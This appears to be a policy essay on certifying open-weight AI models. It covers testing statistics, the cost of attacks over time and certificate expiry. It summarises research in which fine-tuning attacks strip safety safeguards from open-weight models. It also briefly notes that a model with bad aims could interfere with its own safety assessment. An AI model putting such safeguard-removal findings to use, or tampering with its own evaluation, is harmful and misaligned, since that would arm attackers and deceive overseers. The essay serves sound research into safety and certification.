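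One remedy is to keep an old baseline as well as the current one. A certifier could compare each model with those available on, say, 1 January 2026 and limit the total increase in risk to 20%. Three successive 5% increases would fit within that limit, but a fourth would exceed it because the increases compound. But once the public models have passed the limit, blocking another model of the same strength prevents almost nothing. It seems best to report both comparisons, so that readers can see how much risk this release adds and how much the total has risen since the old baseline.

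Supporters of openness can also reply that defences improve. A model that finds old software flaws is less dangerous once people have repaired them, and Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today may become less risky as defenders prepare. This is a good reason to measure the baseline again from time to time, rather than assume that defences have kept up.

### Developers who justify each other

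Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. The first publishes its model because it correctly expects the second to do the same in three months. The second then publishes because the first model is already out.

With the numbers used earlier, the world loses 200 over ten years. The first developer counts only the loss of 5 in the three months before its rival's release, and the second counts no loss. Neither counts the other 195, although together they could have prevented all of it.

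A certifier can close this gap by accepting comparisons only with models that are already public. The first developer must then count the whole ten years, while the second can still cite the first developer's model. The rule leaves the first developer's tolerable chance of danger at 4.8%, which is the same with or without a rival. But it strengthens the case for delay, because the first developer can no longer argue that waiting three months would achieve nothing.

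The rule will sometimes be unfair to the first developer to publish, when a rival really would have published too. But developers have an interest in overstating how close their rivals are, and an assessor can't test a model that has only been promised.

### Models that have no equal

A comparison also fails when a model leads in a dangerous area, because no public model is as strong there. GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case. Barry found it to be the best open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI then used it to turn security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

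The developer of such a model could compare it with closed models instead. Some closed models were at least as capable, but their developers can monitor users and close accounts, so a closed model may pose less risk than an equally capable open one. Kapoor and colleagues rightly caution against assuming that these controls work well. A certifier would have to test them rather than assume they remove all of the risk or none of it.

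A different reply is that publishing a leading model has turned out to be tolerable. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits an earlier post that made this argument. The earlier post said that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, the Anthropic model that caused alarm in April, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out there was little public evidence of much change. "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument, but nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

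It is hard to say how much GLM-5.3 contributed, because people were also using closed models to find flaws. Disclosing a flaw is also different from using it in an attack. The episode is some evidence against immediate catastrophe, but it can't show that the added risk was small.

A model can also add risk by being cheaper than others of similar ability. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that performed about as well on the short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 at advertised prices. A model that is no more capable but costs about one forty-fifth as much may add a lot to the risk from someone attacking thousands of targets. The certifier should therefore compare cost, hardware requirements and ease of use as well as ability.

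If a model is ahead of other models in a dangerous area, the certifier should not claim that its release adds little risk there. The certifier could instead make a claim about a named attacker in that area and use comparisons with other models in the rest. With DeepSeek's separate tiers for each danger, the certifier could at least see which areas need the stronger evidence.

### What a dated comparison is worth

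A certificate of this kind, using two invented models, might read: "On 15 July 2026, after the same fine-tuning, Model M scored no higher than Model N on any of the four tests listed. Model N's weights had been public since June." If the assessors did the work properly, this will remain a true record of what they found, even if new models or methods of attack appear.

The certificate remains true because it covers only the risk that Model M adds to that of Model N. Suppose that in 2027 Model N is found to be capable of helping someone start an epidemic. The certificate would still be correct, but anyone who had taken it to mean that Model M was safe would have been badly misled. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover dangers nobody has thought of, and a comparison may allow a new model to be released with the same unrecognized dangers as the old one.

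The certificate would also remain correct if a new method worked on Model M but not on Model N, because their July test scores would be unchanged. But the inference that M added little risk would be wrong. A developer can use a comparison to judge whether a release makes much difference, given what is already public. A hospital deciding how well to protect its network needs to know how dangerous the public models are, which would require an assessment of Model N.

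## The case that tests cannot support a safety certificate

A hospital that wants to know how dangerous the public models are needs somebody to assess each one individually. Sceptics think no assessor can do this well enough to sign a certificate. An assessor can show that a model is dangerous by attacking it successfully, but if the attacks fail, a different one might still work.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament on 2 February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). He did not expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future. Krueger was talking about attempts to build AI much smarter than people and did not single out open weights.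 Zhang applies the remark to open-weight models. It does seem to matter more for them, since a developer that wrongly believes a hosted model to be safe can still change it.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made much the same point about ordinary programs around 1970, when he argued that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none remain. People still certify many products that contain software, so the sceptics have to explain why this limit matters so much more for an open-weight model.

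### Models too weak to be dangerous

The sceptics' claim is too strong when applied to weak models. An assessor can sometimes show that a model lacks an ability that any dangerous use would need. If a model can't answer undergraduate questions about viruses, it is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, whether or not it refuses such requests. Anthropic calls tests of this sort "rule-out" evaluations.

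A rule-out stops working once the model passes the easy test, because a pass doesn't show whether the model can do the harder and more dangerous thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a company getting close to this point. The model beat its predecessors on a set of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and still made errors that left the resulting protocols unworkable. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the next danger threshold for weapons of mass destruction, but added that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic had limited information about who might build such weapons and which abilities matter to them.

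Anthropic had even less evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had roughly reached the scores that would once have settled the question, so the company relied mainly on impressions of how it handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might with powerful enough software around it. An experimental version of such software had more than doubled the model's performance on one test. All the company's hacking tests had also become too easy for Opus 4.6. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

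Anthropic did not say that certification is impossible, and its phrase "under the current regime" leaves room for better tests. It was also describing a hosted model, but the best open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, so their developers have probably passed the general level of capability at which Anthropic began to have this trouble.

### What a run of passed tests excludes

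If a model is strong enough to be dangerous, the assessor has to argue from attacks that failed. Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The rule of three sets the chance that *n* attacks all fail, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solves for *p* approximately. The exact 95% upper bound is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Nine passed tests rule out only attack success rates above about 28%, so one in four attacks might still succeed. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 passed tests.

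Even 300 passes give little assurance. If the true success rate of attacks is exactly at the 1% limit, the assessor had a 5% chance of seeing no successes, and an attacker who makes 300 fresh attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of at least one.

That is the pessimistic end of the range. For a middle estimate, suppose the assessor starts with no idea of the success rate and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values is 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* failed attacks, the chance that the next *m* also fail is the average for *n* + *m* attacks divided by the average for *n*, or

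(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

A model that has survived 300 attacks has about an even chance of surviving 300 more. If strangers attack it 30,000 more times, its chance of surviving every attack is about 1%.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into the same limit when they began using software to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program that has run for some time without failing has, on similar assumptions, roughly an even chance of running for as long again. That is good enough for a word processor, but designers of airliners commonly want catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

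Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not show that software was reliable enough for life-critical use. They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program so that one can cover for another. If the versions fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities, so each needs only modest testing. But testing cannot establish that they fail independently at such low rates, and experiments had found separately written programs failing on the same inputs. The same doubt applies when an AI developer layers safeguards in the hope that an attacker who beats the first will fail at the second.

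Regulators certify airliners anyway, relying heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software, and they can act when that evidence proves wrong. In 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its flight-control software contributed to two crashes. The issuer of a one-shot certificate could demand the same sort of evidence, but it could not recall the model if that evidence proved wrong.

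### Attackers choose the untested case

All these figures assume that the attacker picks attempts at random from the same pool as the assessor. Suppose the owner of a combination lock with a million possible codes has left it on the factory setting. An assessor who tries 300 random codes will almost certainly fail to open it, and can truthfully report 95% confidence that no more than 1% of codes work. That figure does not measure the risk from a burglar, who will try the factory setting first.

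The assessor could hire experts who also try the factory setting first. That is a much better test, but it can't produce the 1% bound, which depends on random sampling, because experts don't choose attacks at random. A random sample does give a failure rate, but that rate hardly applies to attackers. This trade-off seems to be the sceptics' best argument, and a bigger sample does not remove it.

Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing as computationally prohibitive, because even a standard fine-tuning run involves many separate choices, and safeguards that survive some combinations fail against others. Ten choices with five options each would give nearly ten million combinations.

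### How long safeguards have lasted

Research on tamper resistance has repeatedly gone as the sceptics would predict. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks so that later fine-tuning does little to undo its safeguards. They applied it to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then tried up to 26 attacks. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

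The results on biological weapons looked excellent. On multiple-choice questions related to the subject, where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 70.5%. The model protected with TAR scored 28.1% before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them, while models with earlier safeguards returned to above 60%. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, and it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 10 percentage points.

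Even if TAR had withstood all 26 attacks, which it didn't, the formula would rule out only attack success rates above 11%. The attacks also weren't a random sample, because Tamirisa and colleagues added some after finding that they broke earlier versions of the method. That is sensible engineering, but a developer learns little about the remaining weaknesses by retesting one that has already been fixed.

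Within months, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and another defence. Small changes to the tests overturned the original conclusions. In some cases it was enough to repeat a test with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Qi and colleagues warned against relying too much on such safeguards in their current state. The problem is wider than these two defences. According to Casper and colleagues, research on defences often reports resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed for safeguards added after the main training is only several hundred steps. (One step usually uses several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

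In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic by testing 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried up to 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and usefully a model answered harmful requests, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability. Every model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74. Most of the models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models do not seem to resist tampering better.

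Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps. One defence cut the harmfulness score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence and model in this part of the study. A certificate covering only the weaker attack would have been true but nearly worthless to anyone worried about the stronger one.

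An attacker can also run an attack for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly. They tested six of them on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three versions of one attack that ran for 3,375 steps. All 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On one Llama model, the strongest version of the attack brought all six defended copies to between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended copy.

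The one real exception was a defence called VAA, which kept a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, though the defended model was much less capable than the original from the start. In some other runs, the attack damaged the model's abilities as it removed the safeguards, leaving the attacker with a less useful model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one set of data, and can't say whether VAA would withstand a longer attack.

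This is strong evidence against certifying that a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, because hardly anyone has published comparable tests on them. It also leaves open whether a model's lack of dangerous knowledge can last.

### Knowledge the model never had

One reply to the sceptics is that an assessor may have reason to expect untested attacks to fail. For example, if a model never learned how to make a pathogen, an attacker can't recover that knowledge by removing its refusals. The attacker has to teach the model, which takes suitable data and a lot more training.

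O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Filtering removed about 8% of documents in the main training set, used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

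The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If every run took that long, 300 runs would use roughly 10,000 chip-hours, and the 30,000 runs needed to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000 would use about a million. Leading models are far larger, so testing them would take much more computing time. A good reason to expect failure could therefore replace a great deal of testing.

The following calculation shows how much. Suppose an assessor thinks a model either has a hidden weakness that lets a small share of attacks succeed, or has none, so that every attack fails. The last two columns show the chance that the model has the weakness even after passing 300 tests, first for an assessor who initially thought both possibilities equally likely, and then for one whose knowledge of the filtering had already cut the chance to 10%.

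| Share of attacks that succeed if the weakness exists | Chance of passing 300 tests despite the weakness | Remaining chance of the weakness, starting from 50% | Remaining chance, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 43% | 7.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 49% | 9.7% |

The tests are good at detecting a weakness that 1 in 100 attacks would expose. They provide almost no evidence about a weakness that only 1 in 10,000 would expose, so nearly all the assessor's confidence that the model lacks one has to come from the filtering. The certifier would therefore need to inspect the filter and the training data as well as the finished model. (The earlier estimate of a 1% chance of surviving 30,000 attacks was so low partly because it gave no weight to the possibility that every attack fails.)

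O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard prevented this in the unmodified model, but none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt. This raises the worry about layered safeguards again, although an attacker who already has the relevant documents may not gain much from the model.

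Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove whole fields of science from the training data, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. They add that it may be hard to remove offensive hacking skills without losing defensive ones. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss had little effect, and nobody has shown that the results from small models carry over to large ones. Filtering is promising for biology but doesn't yet help much with hacking, where open-weight models have recently caused the most concern.

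### What a failed attack is worth

The sceptics accept that a successful attack is informative. One dangerous result can be enough to stop a release, and a developer who skips testing will never see it. Their argument against certificates is therefore compatible with support for testing. A certifier that often refuses certificates because models fail tests is doing useful work, even if a pass proves less than people would like.

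How much a pass is worth depends on the testers' skill. Zloczower and colleagues recommend running the same attacks on an undefended model for comparison. If the testers can't make that model dangerous, their failure with the defended one means very little. A certifier could also require each test team to break several models with known weaknesses before it starts. *TamperBench* identified many such models. This would show that the team is competent at known attacks, but not that it would discover a new one.

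Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing the model. The company did not think this posed a significant risk, but it acknowledged that a model with bad aims could interfere with its own assessment. A certifier would want test software that the candidate model had not worked on.

### Whether refusing to certify achieves anything

Amazon, Moonshot and Z.AI published weights in 2026 without a certificate, since nobody issues one. If a certifier refused every applicant on principle, developers would keep publishing weights without one, and readers would have no way to tell a carefully tested model from an untested one. Developers would also have less reason to pay for tests. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks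 before release.

The sceptics can answer that a misleading certificate is worse than none. A hospital might buy a certified model and skip its own checks, or a government might decide that it needn't prepare for misuse. If most readers take "certified" to mean "safe", even a scrupulous certifier could do more harm than good.

But if the law requires a certificate before release, refusing every application would amount to banning open-weight models, including weak ones that an assessor could have shown to be harmless. A certifier shouldn't impose that ban by setting a standard of proof that no test could meet. A legislature should make that decision, because it can weigh the benefits of open weights against the danger.

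### What sceptics would have instead

The mildest alternative is a published test report with no verdict. It would list who attacked the model, what they spent and what they achieved. For part of the report, Zloczower and colleagues suggest a chart of harmfulness and general ability as the attack continues, with an undefended model for comparison. Readers could then see whether a safeguard was still working when the testers stopped or had already begun to fail.

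The drawback is that somebody still has to decide what to do, and a hospital is less able to interpret the chart than the people who drew it.

Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6 gives a written argument that the danger of the model causing a catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". The company had promised such reports to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgements about a model's abilities. Readers can challenge each step of the argument, which they can't do when a test result is only a pass. But the report largely leaves out deliberate misuse by people, the main worry with open weights, and its section on keeping the weights secure would not apply to an open-weight developer.

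Besides wanting better documents, Krueger told the House of Commons committee that independent experts should be able to examine how a company trained a model, on what data, and how it monitors use. An open-weight developer could let them examine everything except the monitoring. Krueger also wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, if necessary by closing the factories that make advanced chips. That would go far beyond refusing to release one model's weights, which is the most an ordinary developer or certifier could do.

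Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, also testified at the hearing. They asked for a system closer to drug approval, in which companies would have to satisfy independent experts before selling a product. Tegmark acknowledged that nobody can currently guarantee that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. If Krueger is right about testing, the experts would in practice have to refuse the most capable models.

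Tegmark's other example is easier to test. He proposed quick trials to check whether chatbots for children encourage suicide. That harm arises in ordinary use, so an assessor can recruit people much like the eventual users and count how often it occurs. The bound from passed tests then applies roughly as it does to a drug, because no attacker is looking for the untested case. The sceptics' argument does not rule out such a certificate for an open-weight model, provided it covers only accidental harm from the version tested.

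## How a correct certificate goes out of date

The weights of a published model never change, but a certificate that was correct on the day of release can become wrong or misleading. Computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. People build new software around the model, fine-tune it to do things it could not do before, and find new ways to defeat its safeguards. Society's defences also change, which can make the model more or less dangerous. A certifier who wants a claim to hold for two years needs to know how fast these things change.

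### Fine-tuning that adds ability

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned existing open-weight Qwen and Llama models on them. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these models learned only by imitating the examples, and further training by trial and error could have improved them substantially.

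*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested many such models under standard conditions. The table shows the percentage of questions that models of two sizes got right on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The "before" scores are for the better of Qwen's own two versions.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
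|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.0 | 28.7 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 20.7 | 52.3 | 10.7 | 39.0 |

The testers let the fine-tuned models write answers up to eight times as long, so the new training may not explain the whole gain. But nobody could have run this test when Qwen published the original models in 2024, because R1's examples did not exist yet. A worst-case fine-tuning test can only use the methods and data available when it is run.

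Other teams then trained the R1-based models further, but most of the improvements they reported disappeared on retesting. DeepScaleR was an exception, raising the smaller model's AIME 2024 score from 28.7% to 37.0%.

By 2026 people were adding hacking ability in a similar way. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 on successful attempts at security tasks by GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. They built the fine-tuned model for defenders. With an hour per task and the same surrounding software, fine-tuning raised Qwen 3.5's score on CyberGym from 29.6% to 58.1%. A certifier who had set the limit at 50% would have passed the original model, but the fine-tuned version would exceed that limit. The training tasks resembled the test, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of hacking.

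GLM-5.2 scored only 43.3% under the same conditions, so the student model outperformed its teacher, probably because Yang and colleagues kept only the successful attempts. A certifier therefore can't assume that the best open-weight model won't improve just because no better public model exists to teach it.

Some gains from later training are harder to measure. The coding company Cursor trained Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 further, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a rise from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured a rise from 65.1 to 73.7, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the original model. The gain on that test was 8.6 points if Cursor's starting figure is right, and 0.7 points if Moonshot's is.

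The pattern is older than these examples. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving models that have already been trained. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The team relied on other researchers' published results and had limited confidence in the individual estimates. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI have since come increasingly from such techniques.

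Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer": taking precautions at a lower level of ability than the one thought dangerous, to leave room for later improvements. The longer a certificate is meant to last, the wider the buffer has to be.

### New software around the same weights

A harness is the software that lets a model use tools, manages its working record and decides when to stop. A better harness can raise a model's score without any change to the weights. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a variation of 15 percentage points in the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on one programming test. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 45.6% on CyberGym when its harness cut off old parts of the record, and 58.1% when the harness summarised them.

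Other studies found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. It had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that gains from harnesses generally shrink as models improve. One elaborate harness added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but 5.5 to Claude 4 Sonnet's. However, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which reviews the dispute, cites a comparison in which the most capable model gained the most on harder tasks.

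If weaker models do gain more, that is bad for old certificates, because a model that was strong at release will be weak by the standards of later years. But all these studies compare harnesses that existed at the time. None of them measured how much an old model gains from a harness written two years later, which a certifier would need to know.

An attacker can also run the model for longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. As prices fall, more people will be able to afford runs this long. In separate tests, AISI found that older models gained less from extra tokens than newer ones did, which should make a certificate go out of date somewhat more slowly.

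### What falling prices do to an attack budget

Suppose an attack costs *C* at release and its cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it costs

*C* / *r*ᵗ

and it reaches some lower figure *K* after

*t* = ln(*C*/*K*) / ln *r*

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributed a roughly threefold yearly fall to better methods. At that rate, the cost of an attack that takes $1 million at release falls 27-fold in three years, to about $37,000. That is below $50,000, the figure that nearly all the terrorist plots in Zhang's review stayed under.

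The threefold rate is only a stand-in, because it is based on the price of running models rather than the cost of attacking them. It also partly reflects newer models that do the same work with less computing. An attacker who switches to one of those no longer needs the certified model, so the certificate is still true but no longer relevant. For an attack on the old weights, the relevant changes are cheaper hardware and better ways of fine-tuning and running them.

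Other published rates differ widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of computation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024, or 1.6-fold a year. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73, or 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of how fast AI methods become more efficient and got a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

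| Yearly fall in cost | What the rate measures | Cost of a $1 million attack after three years | Time until it costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Price of computation | $250,000 | 6.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | Training a model as good as GPT-2 | $64,000 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Better methods of running models | $37,000 | 2.7 years |
| 7.5-fold | Top of Tadepalli's range for efficiency | $2,400 | 1.5 years |

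These figures assume that the whole cost falls. If only $300,000 of the $1 million is for computing and the rest is for salaries, and computing costs fall to a third each year while salaries stay the same, the total after three years is still about $711,000.

Salary costs may fall, though, because AI agents can now do some of the work. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, for a coding test, raising its score from 0% to 37.3% in just over nine hours. This cost $4.62 in model fees and up to about $30 in rented hardware. The original model probably scored zero because it wasn't answering in the expected format, in which case much of the gain may not be new skill. But the person running the agent needed far less expertise than such a job once required.

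If a certifier states the attack budget as an amount of computation instead of a sum of money, cheaper hardware will not make the certificate out of date, although better attack methods still can.

### Weaknesses that somebody finds later

Prices fall gradually, but a new attack can make safeguards useless in a day. Qi and colleagues, for example, overturned the results for the defence TAR within months. If somebody publishes a cheap way round them, an attack that cost $1 million last week might cost a few hundred dollars this week.

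If someone discovers a cheaper way to remove a model's safeguards, whether the certificate was ever correct depends on its wording. The claim "Nobody can remove these safeguards for less than $1 million" was false from the start, because the weakness was already in the weights. "We know of no way to remove these safeguards for less than $1 million" was true until the discovery. A certifier can honestly make only the second claim, and it can become false without warning.

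If the chance of such a discovery is 30% in any year, the claim has a 34% chance of lasting three years (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). At 10% a year, it has a 73% chance. Nobody has good enough records to say which annual rate is closer to the truth. Tse and colleagues warn that the methods for testing safeguards can lead reviewers to overestimate how durable they are, so a certifier should be wary of assuming the 10% rate.

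### When a released model becomes less dangerous

Repairing the software flaws a model can exploit makes the model less dangerous, and CyberGym's scoring reflects this. An attempt counts only if it triggers the flaw in the original program but not in the repaired version.

Repairs can reduce the risk from a model even as it becomes cheaper to run. Suppose a model can break into 1,000 of a hospital group's computers. Over a year, cheaper computing triples the number of attackers who can afford to use the model, while staff repair 950 of the computers. If the risk is proportional to the number of attackers times the number of vulnerable computers, it falls by 85%. If staff repair only 500, the risk rises by 50%.

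A model's advice on making a pathogen is less useful if every company that sells DNA checks its orders for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues think collective safety work might allow the limits for open-weight models to rise over time.

Defences also have to keep up with new models, which may find flaws that nobody has fixed. AISI has warned that cheap, capable open-weight models leave defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A certifier also cannot control whether a hospital installs updates. It would be reckless to certify a model now on the assumption that defences will improve later, but a certifier could reasonably lower its estimate of the danger after defences have improved.

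### How long a claim can last

The claim "Model M is safe" goes out of date fastest, because any of these changes can make it false. The claim "An attack on Model M costs at least $1 million" is also likely to become false within a few years, but a certifier can estimate when.

A claim about accidental harm should last longer if it covers only the unmodified model. Attackers' budgets and new ways of fine-tuning don't affect such a claim, but it could stop being true if people started using the model for something new, such as medical advice.

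A dated record of tests stays true unless somebody finds a mistake in the test, but it becomes much less reassuring as attacks get cheaper. For example, a certificate might record that in November 2026, a team that spent $5 million could not get Model M to answer half of the test questions. If costs fall threefold a year, a team could repeat the whole attack for about $185,000 in November 2029.

To choose a validity period, a certifier needs to know how fast attacks on old weights get cheaper. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and none of the rates in the table measures attacks directly. Better data is fairly easy to collect for open-weight models, because the old weights remain available. A test team could attack the same ten models every year with the best current methods and record what it cost to reach the same score, listing computing,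 labour and data separately. It should try several token budgets, since AISI found that longer tasks need more computation before any attempt succeeds. The certifier would also need records of how long earlier safeguards lasted before somebody broke them. For any claim about actual harm, it would need records of how quickly people repair vulnerable systems.

Until such data exist, a cautious certifier would assume that attack costs will fall quickly. If they fall 7.5-fold a year and the certifier wants an attack to cost at least $50,000 for as long as the certificate is valid, a model that resists a $1 million attack can be certified for about 18 months. To be certified for three years, it would have to resist an attack costing about $21 million. Neither figure allows for the sudden discovery of a cheaper attack.

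## What conditions, expiry and withdrawal can change after release

When a certificate for an open-weight model expires, every copy of the model keeps working as before. Expiry dates, conditions and revocation can only change what people do, so whether they are worth having depends on who would notice and what those people control.

### Drug approvals that come with conditions

The European Union can approve a drug before the evidence is complete. It grants a conditional marketing authorisation if the drug meets an unmet medical need, its benefits seem to outweigh its risks, and the company will probably be able to supply the missing data. The authorisation lasts one year. Before each renewal, the company reports on the studies it promised, and the European Medicines Agency weighs the benefits and risks again.

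Renewal isn't automatic. Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, received a conditional authorisation in 2020. A later trial failed to show that it held the disease back for longer than an existing treatment, and in 2023 the agency recommended against renewal. (The EU approved Blenrep again in 2025, in combination with other drugs.)

The US equivalent, accelerated approval, has no yearly expiry. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the company must then confirm the benefit. If it can't, the FDA has to withdraw the approval, which can be slow.

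Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, is the best-known example. The FDA approved it in February 2011, mainly because of a trial in 463 women. About 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The confirmatory trial, in about 1,700 women, reported in 2019 and found no benefit. In that trial, 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and their babies were no healthier. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and Makena stayed on sale until the approval ended in April 2023, about four years after the trial had failed.

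A European conditional authorisation ends unless somebody renews it, so delay hurts the company, while delay in the American system hurts patients because an accelerated approval continues until somebody ends it. An expiry date on an AI certificate would copy the European default, but it would have less force because people who already have a copy of the model do not need new supplies, as patients do under both systems.

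### Security certificates that run out

Certificates for security products are a closer precedent. Common Criteria certificates normally last five years, after which the scheme archives them. The US standard FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the validation programme with Canada, also normally lists a module as active for five years, then moves it to a "historical" list. Federal agencies should not include modules on that list in new purchases, but they can keep using those they already have if they judge the risk acceptable. NIST keeps a third list for validations it has revoked.

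Nobody recalls expired modules, and they go on encrypting data as before. The expiry date still matters because federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information, so a company that wants to sell to them has to pay for a new validation. Expiry can therefore be useful even if the issuer has no control over the product, but without the purchasing rule it would change little more than a web page.

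The EU's AI Act also limits how long certificates last. They are valid for up to five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and up to four years for the other uses the Act classes as high-risk. The independent assessor that issued a certificate can extend it after a reassessment, and can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. (Many high-risk systems never get one, because the Act lets their developers do the assessment themselves.)

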